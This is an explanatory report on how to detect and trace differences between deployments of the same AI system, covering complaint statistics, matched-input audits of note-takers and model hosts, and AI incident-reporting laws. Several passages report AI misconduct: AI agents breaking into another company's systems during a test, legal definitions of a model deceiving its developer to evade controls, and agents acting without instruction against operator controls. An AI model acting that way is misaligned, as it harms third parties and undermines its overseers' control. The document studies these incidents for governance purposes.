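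An AI company could check whether some deployments' users complain more readily than others by comparing complaints about something that is the same everywhere, such as the price or the login page. If A has 10% of users but sends 20% of complaints about the login page, its users probably complain more readily than others, and a b of 1.25 would be too low. This is only a rough check, because someone who complains about a login page may still not notice a wrong dose.

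### Small deployments

Small deployments take longer to test even when their problems are just as serious. In the betting example, a deployment with 10% of sessions and 20% of reports needs about 143 reports in total to raise an alarm, while one with 1% of sessions and 2% of reports needs about 1,600. Each alarm requires about 30 reports from the deployment being tested, but the smaller deployment takes 11 times as long to produce them.

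If several small deployments share a configuration, the operator can test them as one group. Suppose ten clinics run the same old version, each with 1% of sessions and 2% of reports. Together they have 10% of sessions and 20% of reports, and the test raises an alarm after about 143 reports instead of 1,600. Grouping also reduces the influence of any one doctor who files many reports. But it would hide a fault at a single clinic, and the operator must know which version each clinic runs.

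When clinics have no known configuration in common, the operator can still use the others to judge how seriously to take an unusual count at one of them. This is another use of shrinkage. The expected number of reports from a clinic is its share of use multiplied by the total number of reports. A simple pooled estimate of how far it departs from that number is

(observed reports + k) / (expected reports + k)

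The value of k depends on how much clinics differ beyond chance. Suppose 200 clinics are each expected to send one report a month. If they differed only by chance, the variance of their counts would be about 1. If the observed variance is 1.25, the extra 0.25 reflects lasting differences between clinics, and k is 1/0.25, or 4. Smaller differences would give a larger k and pull every estimate closer to 1.

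| Deployment | Expected | Observed | Simple ratio | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic X, one month | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Clinic Y, one month | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Clinic X, six months | 6 | 24 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Large hospital, one month | 100 | 200 | 2 | 1.96 |

After one month, clinic X has the highest simple ratio, but about four of the 200 clinics would send four or more reports by chance. The pooled estimates correctly put the large hospital first, because its 100 extra reports are very unlikely to be due to chance. If clinic X keeps sending four times the expected number, its estimate rises to 2.8 after six months and overtakes the hospital's.

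Pooling makes the estimates steadier, but it can't correct for a doctor at clinic X who reports errors more readily than doctors elsewhere.

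## How is a reported difference confirmed and traced to a cause?

When a signal suggests that two deployments differ, investigators need to confirm it by giving both the same work and comparing the results. If the results differ, they can change one part of the configuration at a time until the difference disappears. Researchers have used this method to test note-takers and companies that host the same open model, and they have found many differences but explained far fewer.

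### Running the same cases through both deployments

In a *matched-input test*, investigators run the same cases through each deployment and check every output, whether or not anyone complained about it. The mix of patients and the doctors' reporting habits then can't affect the result. Suppose investigators play recordings of 200 consultations to the note-takers at North and South:

| | South's dose right | South's dose wrong |
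|---|---|---|
| **North's dose right** | 177 | 3 |
| **North's dose wrong** | 14 | 6 |

North's system makes 20 errors and South's makes nine. The useful cases for comparing them are the 17 in which only one system was wrong, and North's was wrong in 14 of them. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

A language model's output can vary from run to run, so investigators should also compare each system with itself. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports that an official API showed no difference from itself on 12 test prompts, while all six third-party routes to the model differed from the official API.

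### The audit of three note-takers

Fox and colleagues' audit, mentioned earlier for its error rates, was a matched-input test of three competing products, A, B and C. For all but one of the 142 consultations, A generated two notes, using different templates, and B and C generated one each. The remaining consultation had a note only from C, making 565 notes in all.

An AI model read every note 12 times, looking for one particular kind of error in 11 of the readings and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 confirmed findings. Some describe the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors, or 352 to 529 by another grouping method.

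A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the two clinicians also accepted all 13 findings they saw that the process had rejected. The process may therefore have discarded many real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever it flagged.

| Product | Notes | Confirmed findings per note | Notes with at least one |
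|---|---|---|---|
| A | 282 | 0.45 | 21.3% |
| B | 141 | 1.52 | 40.4% |
| C | 142 | 1.94 | 42.3% |

Product A looks much better than B and C, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products. The inputs did not fully match, because A received written transcripts while B and C worked from audio. The ranking also depends on the reviewer. Under lenient instructions, the share of proposed errors upheld differed 1.2-fold between products, down from 4.5-fold, and B and C changed places.

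The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. All 53 findings about missing diagnoses came from A, and they occurred with both of its templates. A's easier input can't explain this, because a written transcript should make a spoken diagnosis harder to miss. Only B and C wrote up telephone calls as if the doctor had examined the patient.

The same method would work for comparing two hospitals' deployments of one product. The whole audit cost about $530 in model calls, but Fox and colleagues warn that a smaller one of 115 notes would not be enough to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

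### Testing whether two services give the same answers

Investigators can also compare outputs without deciding which are correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a way to check whether a hosted model behaves like the version its developer published. The tester sends both the same prompts, collects several answers to each, and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. The test then calculates

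distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them

where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from each matches at only nine. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the two behaved identically, the last average would also be about 12 and the distance about 0. To see whether 6 could be chance, the tester can shuffle the labels on the answers many times and count how often the distance is at least as large.

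With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that the researchers had altered by lowering its precision or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in its text). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven (35%) differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1.

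Two deployments can give different answers without one being worse. On a programming test, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs for running the same model and found that their answers often differed more than their scores did. If two deployments each get 80 of 100 tasks right but fail on different tasks, some users will have good reason to complain about a difference that the average doesn't show.

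A failed equality test also doesn't prove that a company has substituted another model. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues added system prompts to genuine models in *AgentProv* (2026), Gao and colleagues' test rejected them 67% of the time. The *AgentProv* test offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and rejected genuine models with added prompts 7% of the time, though the prompt experiment covered only five models.

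The 67% are not all false alarms for someone investigating inconsistent behavior, because a hidden prompt is a real difference in configuration. They could use both tests. If the answers differ but the choice of tools doesn't, changed instructions are a more likely cause than a different model.

Passing a test is also limited evidence, because a match on the tested samples does not prove that a service is faithful in general (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026).

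The service may also change before anyone tests it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked about some of them, two hosting companies said they could not share details. Regular samples would let an investigator compare today's answers with those from before a complaint. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for detecting such changes that costs about one-thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only a model's answers.

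### How much do hosts of one model differ?

Moonshot AI, the company that develops the Kimi models, began testing other hosts after users complained about the models' tool calls. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends the same 4,000 requests to each host. It measures whether the model calls a tool when the official service does, using a score that penalizes both missed and unwanted calls, and whether the calls have the required format. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 in November 2025:

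| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Repeated runs of the official service agreed with each other only 84% of the time on average, so Moonshot treats any score above 80% as acceptable. Without that baseline, a host with 81% would look faulty. The two measures also separate errors in when a service calls tools from errors in how it formats the calls. Together's service called tools at about the right times but got the format wrong in more than a quarter of calls, while Groq's got the format right but called tools at the wrong times.

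Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so independent tests are valuable. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, runs the official weights itself and compares hosts with that copy on tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. In its *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, 11 hosts of the newer Kimi K3 scored between 95% and 101% of that copy's score. The hosts may have improved since 2025, but the model and the tests also changed.

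*Token Arena* (2026) found that scores on a programming test ranged from 80.5% to 86.2% across 19 endpoints offering OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The software running the model can make a larger difference on its own. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Pape and colleagues that changed only this software and kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same. Scores on a set of math problems differed by up to 16.6 percentage points across the five programs tested.

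### Separating the system from its users and tasks

Suppose North's drafts contain 16 wrong doses per 200 consultations and South's contain four. Investigators can replay each hospital's recordings through both systems:

| Wrong doses per 200 consultations | North's system | South's system |
|---|---|---|
| North's consultations | 16 | 8 |
| South's consultations | 8 | 4 |

North's system doubles the number of errors on either hospital's consultations, and North's consultations double the number on either system. Together they produce the fourfold gap. But a recording also preserves the effects of the microphone. If North's microphones are poor, its recordings will cause errors on South's system too, and the table will make North's consultations look like the cause. To test the microphones, investigators would have to record the same conversation with both hospitals' equipment.

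If nobody has kept recordings, a hospital can randomly assign each new consultation to one of the two configurations, so that both get similar doctors and patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, investigators would need to check about 2,300 notes from each configuration. If they relied on complaints and doctors reported 10% of errors, they would need about 23,500 notes from each. The doctors should not know which configuration they are using, because knowing could change how closely they check the notes.

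Such a trial can also measure the wrong thing. Fox and colleagues cite a randomized trial of two note-taking products that covered 48,349 visits, but the researchers surveyed doctors about errors instead of checking the notes. The trial could therefore compare doctors' experiences but not the products' error rates.

The easiest option is to match past cases by specialty, number of drugs and whether the consultation was by telephone, but this gives the weakest evidence because the cases may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Fox and colleagues cite a UK hospital trust's evaluation of four products, in which accuracy varied with the clinical workflow rather than with the product. A poor match between two clinics could therefore produce a gap that their software didn't cause.

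### From a complaint to its cause

Complaints about Kimi K2's tool calls led to one of the best-documented searches for a cause. An engineer ran Moonshot's 4,000 requests through vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that this produced only 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service.

Before a model can answer, software turns the conversation into one text. The engineer prepared this text outside vLLM and sent it to the same model through a simpler interface. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM prepared the text. vLLM was dropping a setting that adds a marker at the start of the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

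After fixes for this and two smaller formatting problems, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, some because the model called tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's official service had a component that prevented this, but vLLM did not. Most of the original gap therefore came from faults that the engineers could fix, and part of the rest came from vLLM's lack of that component.

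This worked because the engineer could inspect every layer of the system. Customers usually can't, so their conclusions are less certain. In the audit of 96 endpoints described earlier, four did not resemble the model they advertised. Parikh retested them with different settings. One endpoint, advertised as Kimi K2.5, gave answers like the older Kimi K2's. When Parikh turned off reasoning at other hosts of K2.5, three of them gave K2-like answers too. The first host had probably turned reasoning off, although a host serving K2 would look the same.

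The evidence was stronger for the endpoint that served Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. On each of three test messages, it billed exactly as many input tokens as Gemma 4's own hosts did. The company replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. The other two cases, one of them at the model developer's own API, remained unresolved.

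### What complaints turn out to be

Many complaints do not lead to a fault at all. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, studied feedback on Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, the company behind it. They sorted 107 comments from about three months of use, of which 42 concerned missing or inadequate chart entries and 26 contained praise. They list only 19 outcomes:

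| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| The company explained something to the customer | 7 |
| The company improved the product | 6 |
| The user wanted the product customized | 4 |
| The user wanted a new feature | 2 |

Fewer than a third of the listed outcomes were improvements to the product. At least 62 comments without praise have no listed outcome, so the share of all complaints that revealed a fault is unknown. Some of the explanations were about how customers had configured the software. A configuration mistake at one clinic could make the product work worse there than elsewhere, even if the company classes the complaint as a misunderstanding.

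One clinician complained that a draft had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced this to vague instructions for telling speakers apart. It rewrote them to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at identifying speakers. Such complaints then fell, but there had been only eight, and it is hard to know which change helped. Since the instructions were presumably the same for every customer, this was probably a fault in the whole product and not an inconsistency between deployments.

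Overall, error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while praise rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues attribute this to their fixes, but frustrated users may also have stopped commenting.

In a matched-input test, the team ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same 823 cases and scored the notes against criteria written by clinicians. The median score was 84% for the original version and stayed between 83% and 84% through three rounds of changes to the instructions and software. It rose to about 95% when the team switched to newer AI models. The earlier changes may have solved the problems users reported, but the test provides little evidence that they improved the typical note.

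### Faults that appear only in long or resumed sessions

Short tests can miss faults that users run into every day. If a deployment has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, a test of 1,000 single questions would produce about one failure, which is easy to dismiss as chance. But about 18% of 200-step sessions would contain at least one failure. Gao and colleagues tested answers of at most 250 tokens, and Parikh asked for one word at a time, so neither test was designed to find such faults.

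Kimi's newer set of checks for hosts includes difficult math problems with answers of up to 98,304 tokens. Long answers can expose errors in stored intermediate results or damage from lower precision that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

Other faults depend on what is already in the conversation. In the vLLM investigation, if the model had earlier called a tool without writing any text, the software inserted a stray piece of code where the empty text should have been. In other cases, the conversation contained tool calls from another system, with labels in an unfamiliar format. The model copied that format in its own calls, which vLLM then discarded. Neither problem could appear in the first message of a new conversation.

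Length limits can also make two deployments suddenly behave differently. Li and colleagues note that the amount of text a host accepts has a threshold effect, unlike its price or speed. Databricks accepts about 205,000 tokens for Kimi K3, while the other ten hosts that Artificial Analysis lists accept a million. A programmer might notice no difference between Databricks and another host until a session exceeds the lower limit.

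To test for these faults, investigators can save a session in which a user reported a problem and give its history to each deployment. Comparing only the next reply can isolate one step but misses mistakes that build up over many steps. Having each deployment repeat the whole task can catch those mistakes but requires more runs, because small random differences early on can lead to very different sessions.

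A resumed session is harder to reproduce because the pause can trigger the fault, as it did with the deletion bug in Claude Code. To reproduce that bug, testers would have had to use the same version as customers, leave a session idle for over an hour, and then resume it.

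## Would today's AI incident rules and databases reveal such differences?

No public incident database or AI law is likely to reveal that a note-taker gets more doses wrong at one hospital than at another. To do so, a reporting channel would have to accept reports from users, identify the exact configuration behind each report, record how much each system is used, and combine reports across deployments for comparison. None of the main channels meets all four conditions. The laws also cover only severe incidents, while a difference between two hospitals would appear mainly in small errors that staff correct.

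### Databases built from news

Anyone can submit an entry to the AI Incident Database, and its definition of an incident includes near harm as well as harm. Most contributors pass on news articles rather than report problems they have had with a product. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 1,460 incidents in the database, from 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors had sent 84% of those submissions.

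The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor that takes no reports from users. Language models sort news articles into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Articles about the same event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart, so an accident that leads to a lawsuit may count twice.

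An event has to pass six stages to appear in either database. Someone must notice the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and tell someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. The pass rates multiply, so if half of the events that reached each stage passed it, only about 1.6% of all events would appear in the database. If the pass rate at each stage were 60% for North and 50% for South, North would have about three times as many entries for the same number of problems.

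Incident databases that rely on news coverage are most likely to record dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers and least likely to record slow or scattered harms. For example, journalists are unlikely to write about a doctor who corrects a wrong dose in an AI-written draft.

There is also no agreed way to count a recurring fault. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists counting harm spread across many deployments of one model as an unresolved problem. If an editor records wrong doses at ten hospitals as one incident, nobody can use the entry to compare those hospitals.

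### What a rising count can mean

The same 2026 framework names four problems with raw incident counts. Incidents are complex and lack standard categories, so analyses are inconsistent. A system may have a higher count because it is more harmful or because it is more widely used, and the count alone doesn't show which. Analysts can mistake missing data for an absence of harm. Counts also depend on how readily people report incidents.

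To address the first problem, the analyst writes a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. For the second, the analyst estimates harm and exposure separately. If the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate, so that a gap in the data is not mistaken for safety. For the fourth, the framework compares two periods instead of relying on totals. If people report the same share of harms in both periods, the bias cancels out, as it does when a hospital compares its current reports with its past ones.

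The researchers tried this on US conversations in which people sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a response as harmful if it encouraged thoughts of either or failed to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times as many |
| Harms to individuals, without duplicates or general articles | 1 | 4 | 4 times as many |
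| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

The estimates suggest that the number of harmful responses grew much less than the number of entries, and that each conversation became safer. Someone who looked only at the entries would instead conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous. The researchers give only about a 59% probability that conversations became safer, 10% that they became more harmful, and 32% that the data can't settle the matter.

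The method would not show whether one chatbot was worse than another, because it assumes that all chatbots give undesirable responses at the same rate. The researchers applied OpenAI's published figures for its own models to every chatbot because they lacked similar data from other companies. An analyst could apply the framework to a single hospital's note-taker, but public sources include neither its errors nor the number of notes it has written.

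### What the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. One applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the *provider*, the company that supplies the system, to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The deadline is 15 days, or 10 if someone died, or two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

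Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. Under the Act, providers of AI medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, presumably because EU device law already covers injuries.

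The high-risk duty has little practical effect yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on them because they include the criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, counts incident reporting among the duties of the high-risk regime.

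The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the model, the software version and the number of users affected. These would have helped GM's investigators, who could not tell a new switch from an old one by its part number. But it has no specific fields for a system prompt, settings or serving hardware. It also has no field for total use, so an authority that learned of 50 affected users could not tell whether the system had 100 users or a million.

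The Act's other reporting duty requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, quoting the law). The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026 (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

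A recent change could make reports easier to combine. When the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the AI Office will receive the incident reports on that system, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident they learn of. One body could therefore see reports from several countries, but the 2026 framework found no mandate to consolidate or publish them.

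The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale. This monitoring could cover small errors, and a provider could use the data to compare its customers' deployments. But the Act does not specify how to analyze the data, so a provider could instead average it across all customers.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a *critical safety incident* in four ways:

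- unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can use the same portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. By law, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but not the model's version or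 how much it was used.

New York's law takes effect at the beginning of 2027. It uses California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, Illinois will do much the same, and no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its limits.

The White House nevertheless began to ask for such reports in October 2026. Its new AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defense official in charge of designing a process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the practices cover significant actions that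 an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also cover near misses.

The practices include keeping tamper-resistant logs and reconstructing what the agent did, which would help investigators find a cause. But they concern training and testing, whereas the faults that Claude Code customers encountered in 2026 were in a product already on sale.

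| Channel | Reports from users? | Exact configuration? | Exposure? | Reports combined across deployments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, but mostly news articles | Rarely | No | By event, not by deployment |
| OECD monitor | No | Rarely | No | By event, not by deployment |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers must report | Model and version, in the draft form | Only users affected | Commission receives notices |
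| EU, most powerful models | Developers must report | Not specified in the Act | Not specified in the Act | AI Office receives reports |
| California | Yes | Not required | Not required | Yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, from 2027 | Developers must report | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| US federal practices | Developers, voluntarily | Detailed logs | Not applicable before release | Agencies receive reports |

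### Why severity thresholds hide small differences

A severity threshold excludes most of the reports that would reveal a difference. Suppose again that the note-taker gets 200 doses wrong at North and 400 at South, this time in a single month, and that doctors report 10% of these errors, 20 at North and 40 at South. If the note-taker wrote the same number of notes at each hospital and had the same error rate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

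Now suppose that one wrong dose in 1,000 seriously harms a patient and that only those cases count. The two hospitals together have 600 wrong doses a month, so even if they reported every such case, they would take 100 months, more than eight years, to produce 60 reports. The company would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

A threshold can also reverse the comparison. If South's pharmacists catch nearly every wrong dose and North's catch few, North will have more serious incidents even though its note-taker makes half as many errors. The reports would then reveal a real danger at North, but the cause would be North's weaker checks, not its software.

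These laws are meant to ensure that authorities learn of rare disasters, each of which deserves its own investigation, and a high reporting threshold is reasonable for that purpose. They were not meant for comparing deployments, which requires reports of smaller incidents that no other AI law collects.

### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

It is sometimes unclear whether even a serious event meets the threshold. In summer 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the EU.

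A California state official told a hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the state's emergency services office said SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

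Lawyers disagree about whether EU rules required the incident to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* on the legal site Lawfare, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the duty unclear, because the incident caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, says the Act may not cover the model involved.

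The AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By October it was also investigating Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In late November the Commission was still questioning both companies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had confirmed in September that OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

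Officials and lawyers cannot agree on whether a break-in at another company must be reported, so a dose that a doctor corrected falls far below the reporting threshold. They also disagree about what a developer must disclose about its own tests. Resolving the dispute either way would do little for customers of a product that works badly at one site.

### Three diagnoses

GovAI, an AI policy research organization, sees the main weakness in what happens after an incident. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government testers, and disclosures by AI companies and victims. The EU doesn't require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons between developers. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must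 keep.

Rules on keeping data would also help with inconsistent behavior, because an investigator cannot replay a session if the company has deleted the logs or the old version of the model. But GovAI's recommendations cover what advanced AI agents do, including during training and internal use, and would not by themselves produce a count of complaints from each hospital.

Matias and Zhang (2026), of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law misses many risks because it defines its scope by the money and computing power used to train a model. They think better criteria would be a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which it works. They also point out that developers of open-weight models cannot observe incidents when other companies run the models, so reporting should cover the whole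 supply chain.

This diagnosis applies to inconsistent behavior because, as Parikh found, the same open model can behave differently from one host to another. A law that requires reports only from the original developer could miss such faults, because the developer may never see them. Matias and Zhang add that transparency efforts will be unreliable without standards for AI incidents.

Bastians and Herbosch argue that the weakness is in the EU reporting duty itself. If they are right, a company could comply fully with the law and still not have to report a future incident of public concern. Clearer wording would fix that, but it would add few of the reports of minor incidents needed to compare deployments unless it also lowered the reporting threshold.

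### The case against broader duties

Regulators could receive more reports than they can read if the law required companies to forward every small error. If doctors everywhere commented on drafts as often as those in San Francisco, a product that wrote 10 million notes a year would draw about 93,000 comments, more than all the vehicle complaints NHTSA struggled to read in 2014. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a similar difficulty inside AI companies, where staff must sort through large numbers of automated alerts.

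The burden would be especially heavy under Article 73, because after each report the provider must investigate and assess the risk, and the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Applying those steps to every corrected dose would be absurd. This is a strong argument against treating each small error as an incident, but a weaker one against collecting totals, since nobody would have to investigate each error.

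Automated monitoring cannot fully replace reports from people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Broad reporting duties might also make companies less candid. Hoefer points out that a useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. A company could respond by writing vaguer reports or by making it harder for users to complain. Matias and Zhang write that New York's law already gives some organizations a reason to avoid reporting. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but someone may still be able to use the facts in a lawsuit. GovAI suggests piloting a *safe harbor*, which would protect companies that report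 early and candidly.

Confidentiality can reduce this fear, but it also keeps information from customers. California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law. The state will publish a yearly summary starting in 2027, but it will not identify the models involved, according to CalMatters. A hospital could not tell from the summary whether its own note-taking software used one of those models.

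## What would a reporting system built for this purpose look like?

A system for finding inconsistent behavior would collect minor errors as well as serious ones, label each report with the AI system's configuration, and regularly compare configurations. When Dai and colleagues revised their proposal for combining users' reports in June 2026, they knew of no public system of that kind in mainstream use for AI. But several research groups have proposed designs, and most of the parts needed already exist somewhere.

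### Four proposals

Dai and colleagues call their design *aggregated individual reporting*. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience at any time, an administrator looks for patterns in the accumulated reports, and certain patterns lead to action. To show why the patterns matter, they describe how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. A bank could answer 500 complaints one by one without noticing that 400 came from the same branch. Researchers who analyzed the complaints together found troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from the complaints as a whole.

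*Flaw disclosure* treats each report as worth acting on by itself. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source form that can send one report to several AI developers, security agencies and databases at once. This suits a researcher who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several chatbots, because a single demonstration may be enough for a developer to act on. Dai and colleagues would reuse much of this system, but they consider it insufficient because it doesn't require anyone to aggregate the reports.

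*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-tier government system. AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could voluntarily report lesser ones. The criteria would start narrow because broad ones could swamp an agency with low-priority reports. Longpre and colleagues prefer to accept reports of every kind of flaw and sort them with a few early questions.

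A system for comparing deployments works better if it collects reports of minor incidents as well as severe ones, because severe incidents are too rare to support a comparison on their own. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody. Broad collection may bring in more reports than people can read, so software should count the minor ones and people should read the few that need judgment.

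Wei and Heim studied nine US industries and set out seven choices that any designer has to make:

- whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether to cover safety, security or violations of rights
- whether to include hazards and near misses or only actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who can know the reporter's identity
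- what happens after a report arrives

They warn that one system rarely achieves both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer information. A system for comparing deployments should aim for learning, because it needs reports of small errors from doctors who may themselves have overlooked some of them.

None of the four proposals focuses on comparing deployments of one product, though the one by Dai and colleagues comes closest because it can compare groups of users.

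### The parts

The design below combines published ideas with some inferences about what this particular purpose requires.

| Part | Already in use or proposed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Short form inside the product | Feedback command in Codex; forms for AI flaws | Only three required answers |
| Automatic configuration stamp | Codex reports linked to hardware | Instructions, settings and connected software as well |
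| Exposure counts | Researchers' calls for usage figures | Separate counts for each configuration |
| Removal of duplicates | Merging of aviation reports about one event | Merging by note, never by fault |
| Scheduled check | Sequential tests for groups with too many reports | One test per configuration, every week |
| Threshold for investigation | Results that trigger action | Published deadlines; a faster route for serious harm |
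| Reply to the reporter | Aviation newsletter; outreach to reporters | A list of other notes that may be wrong |

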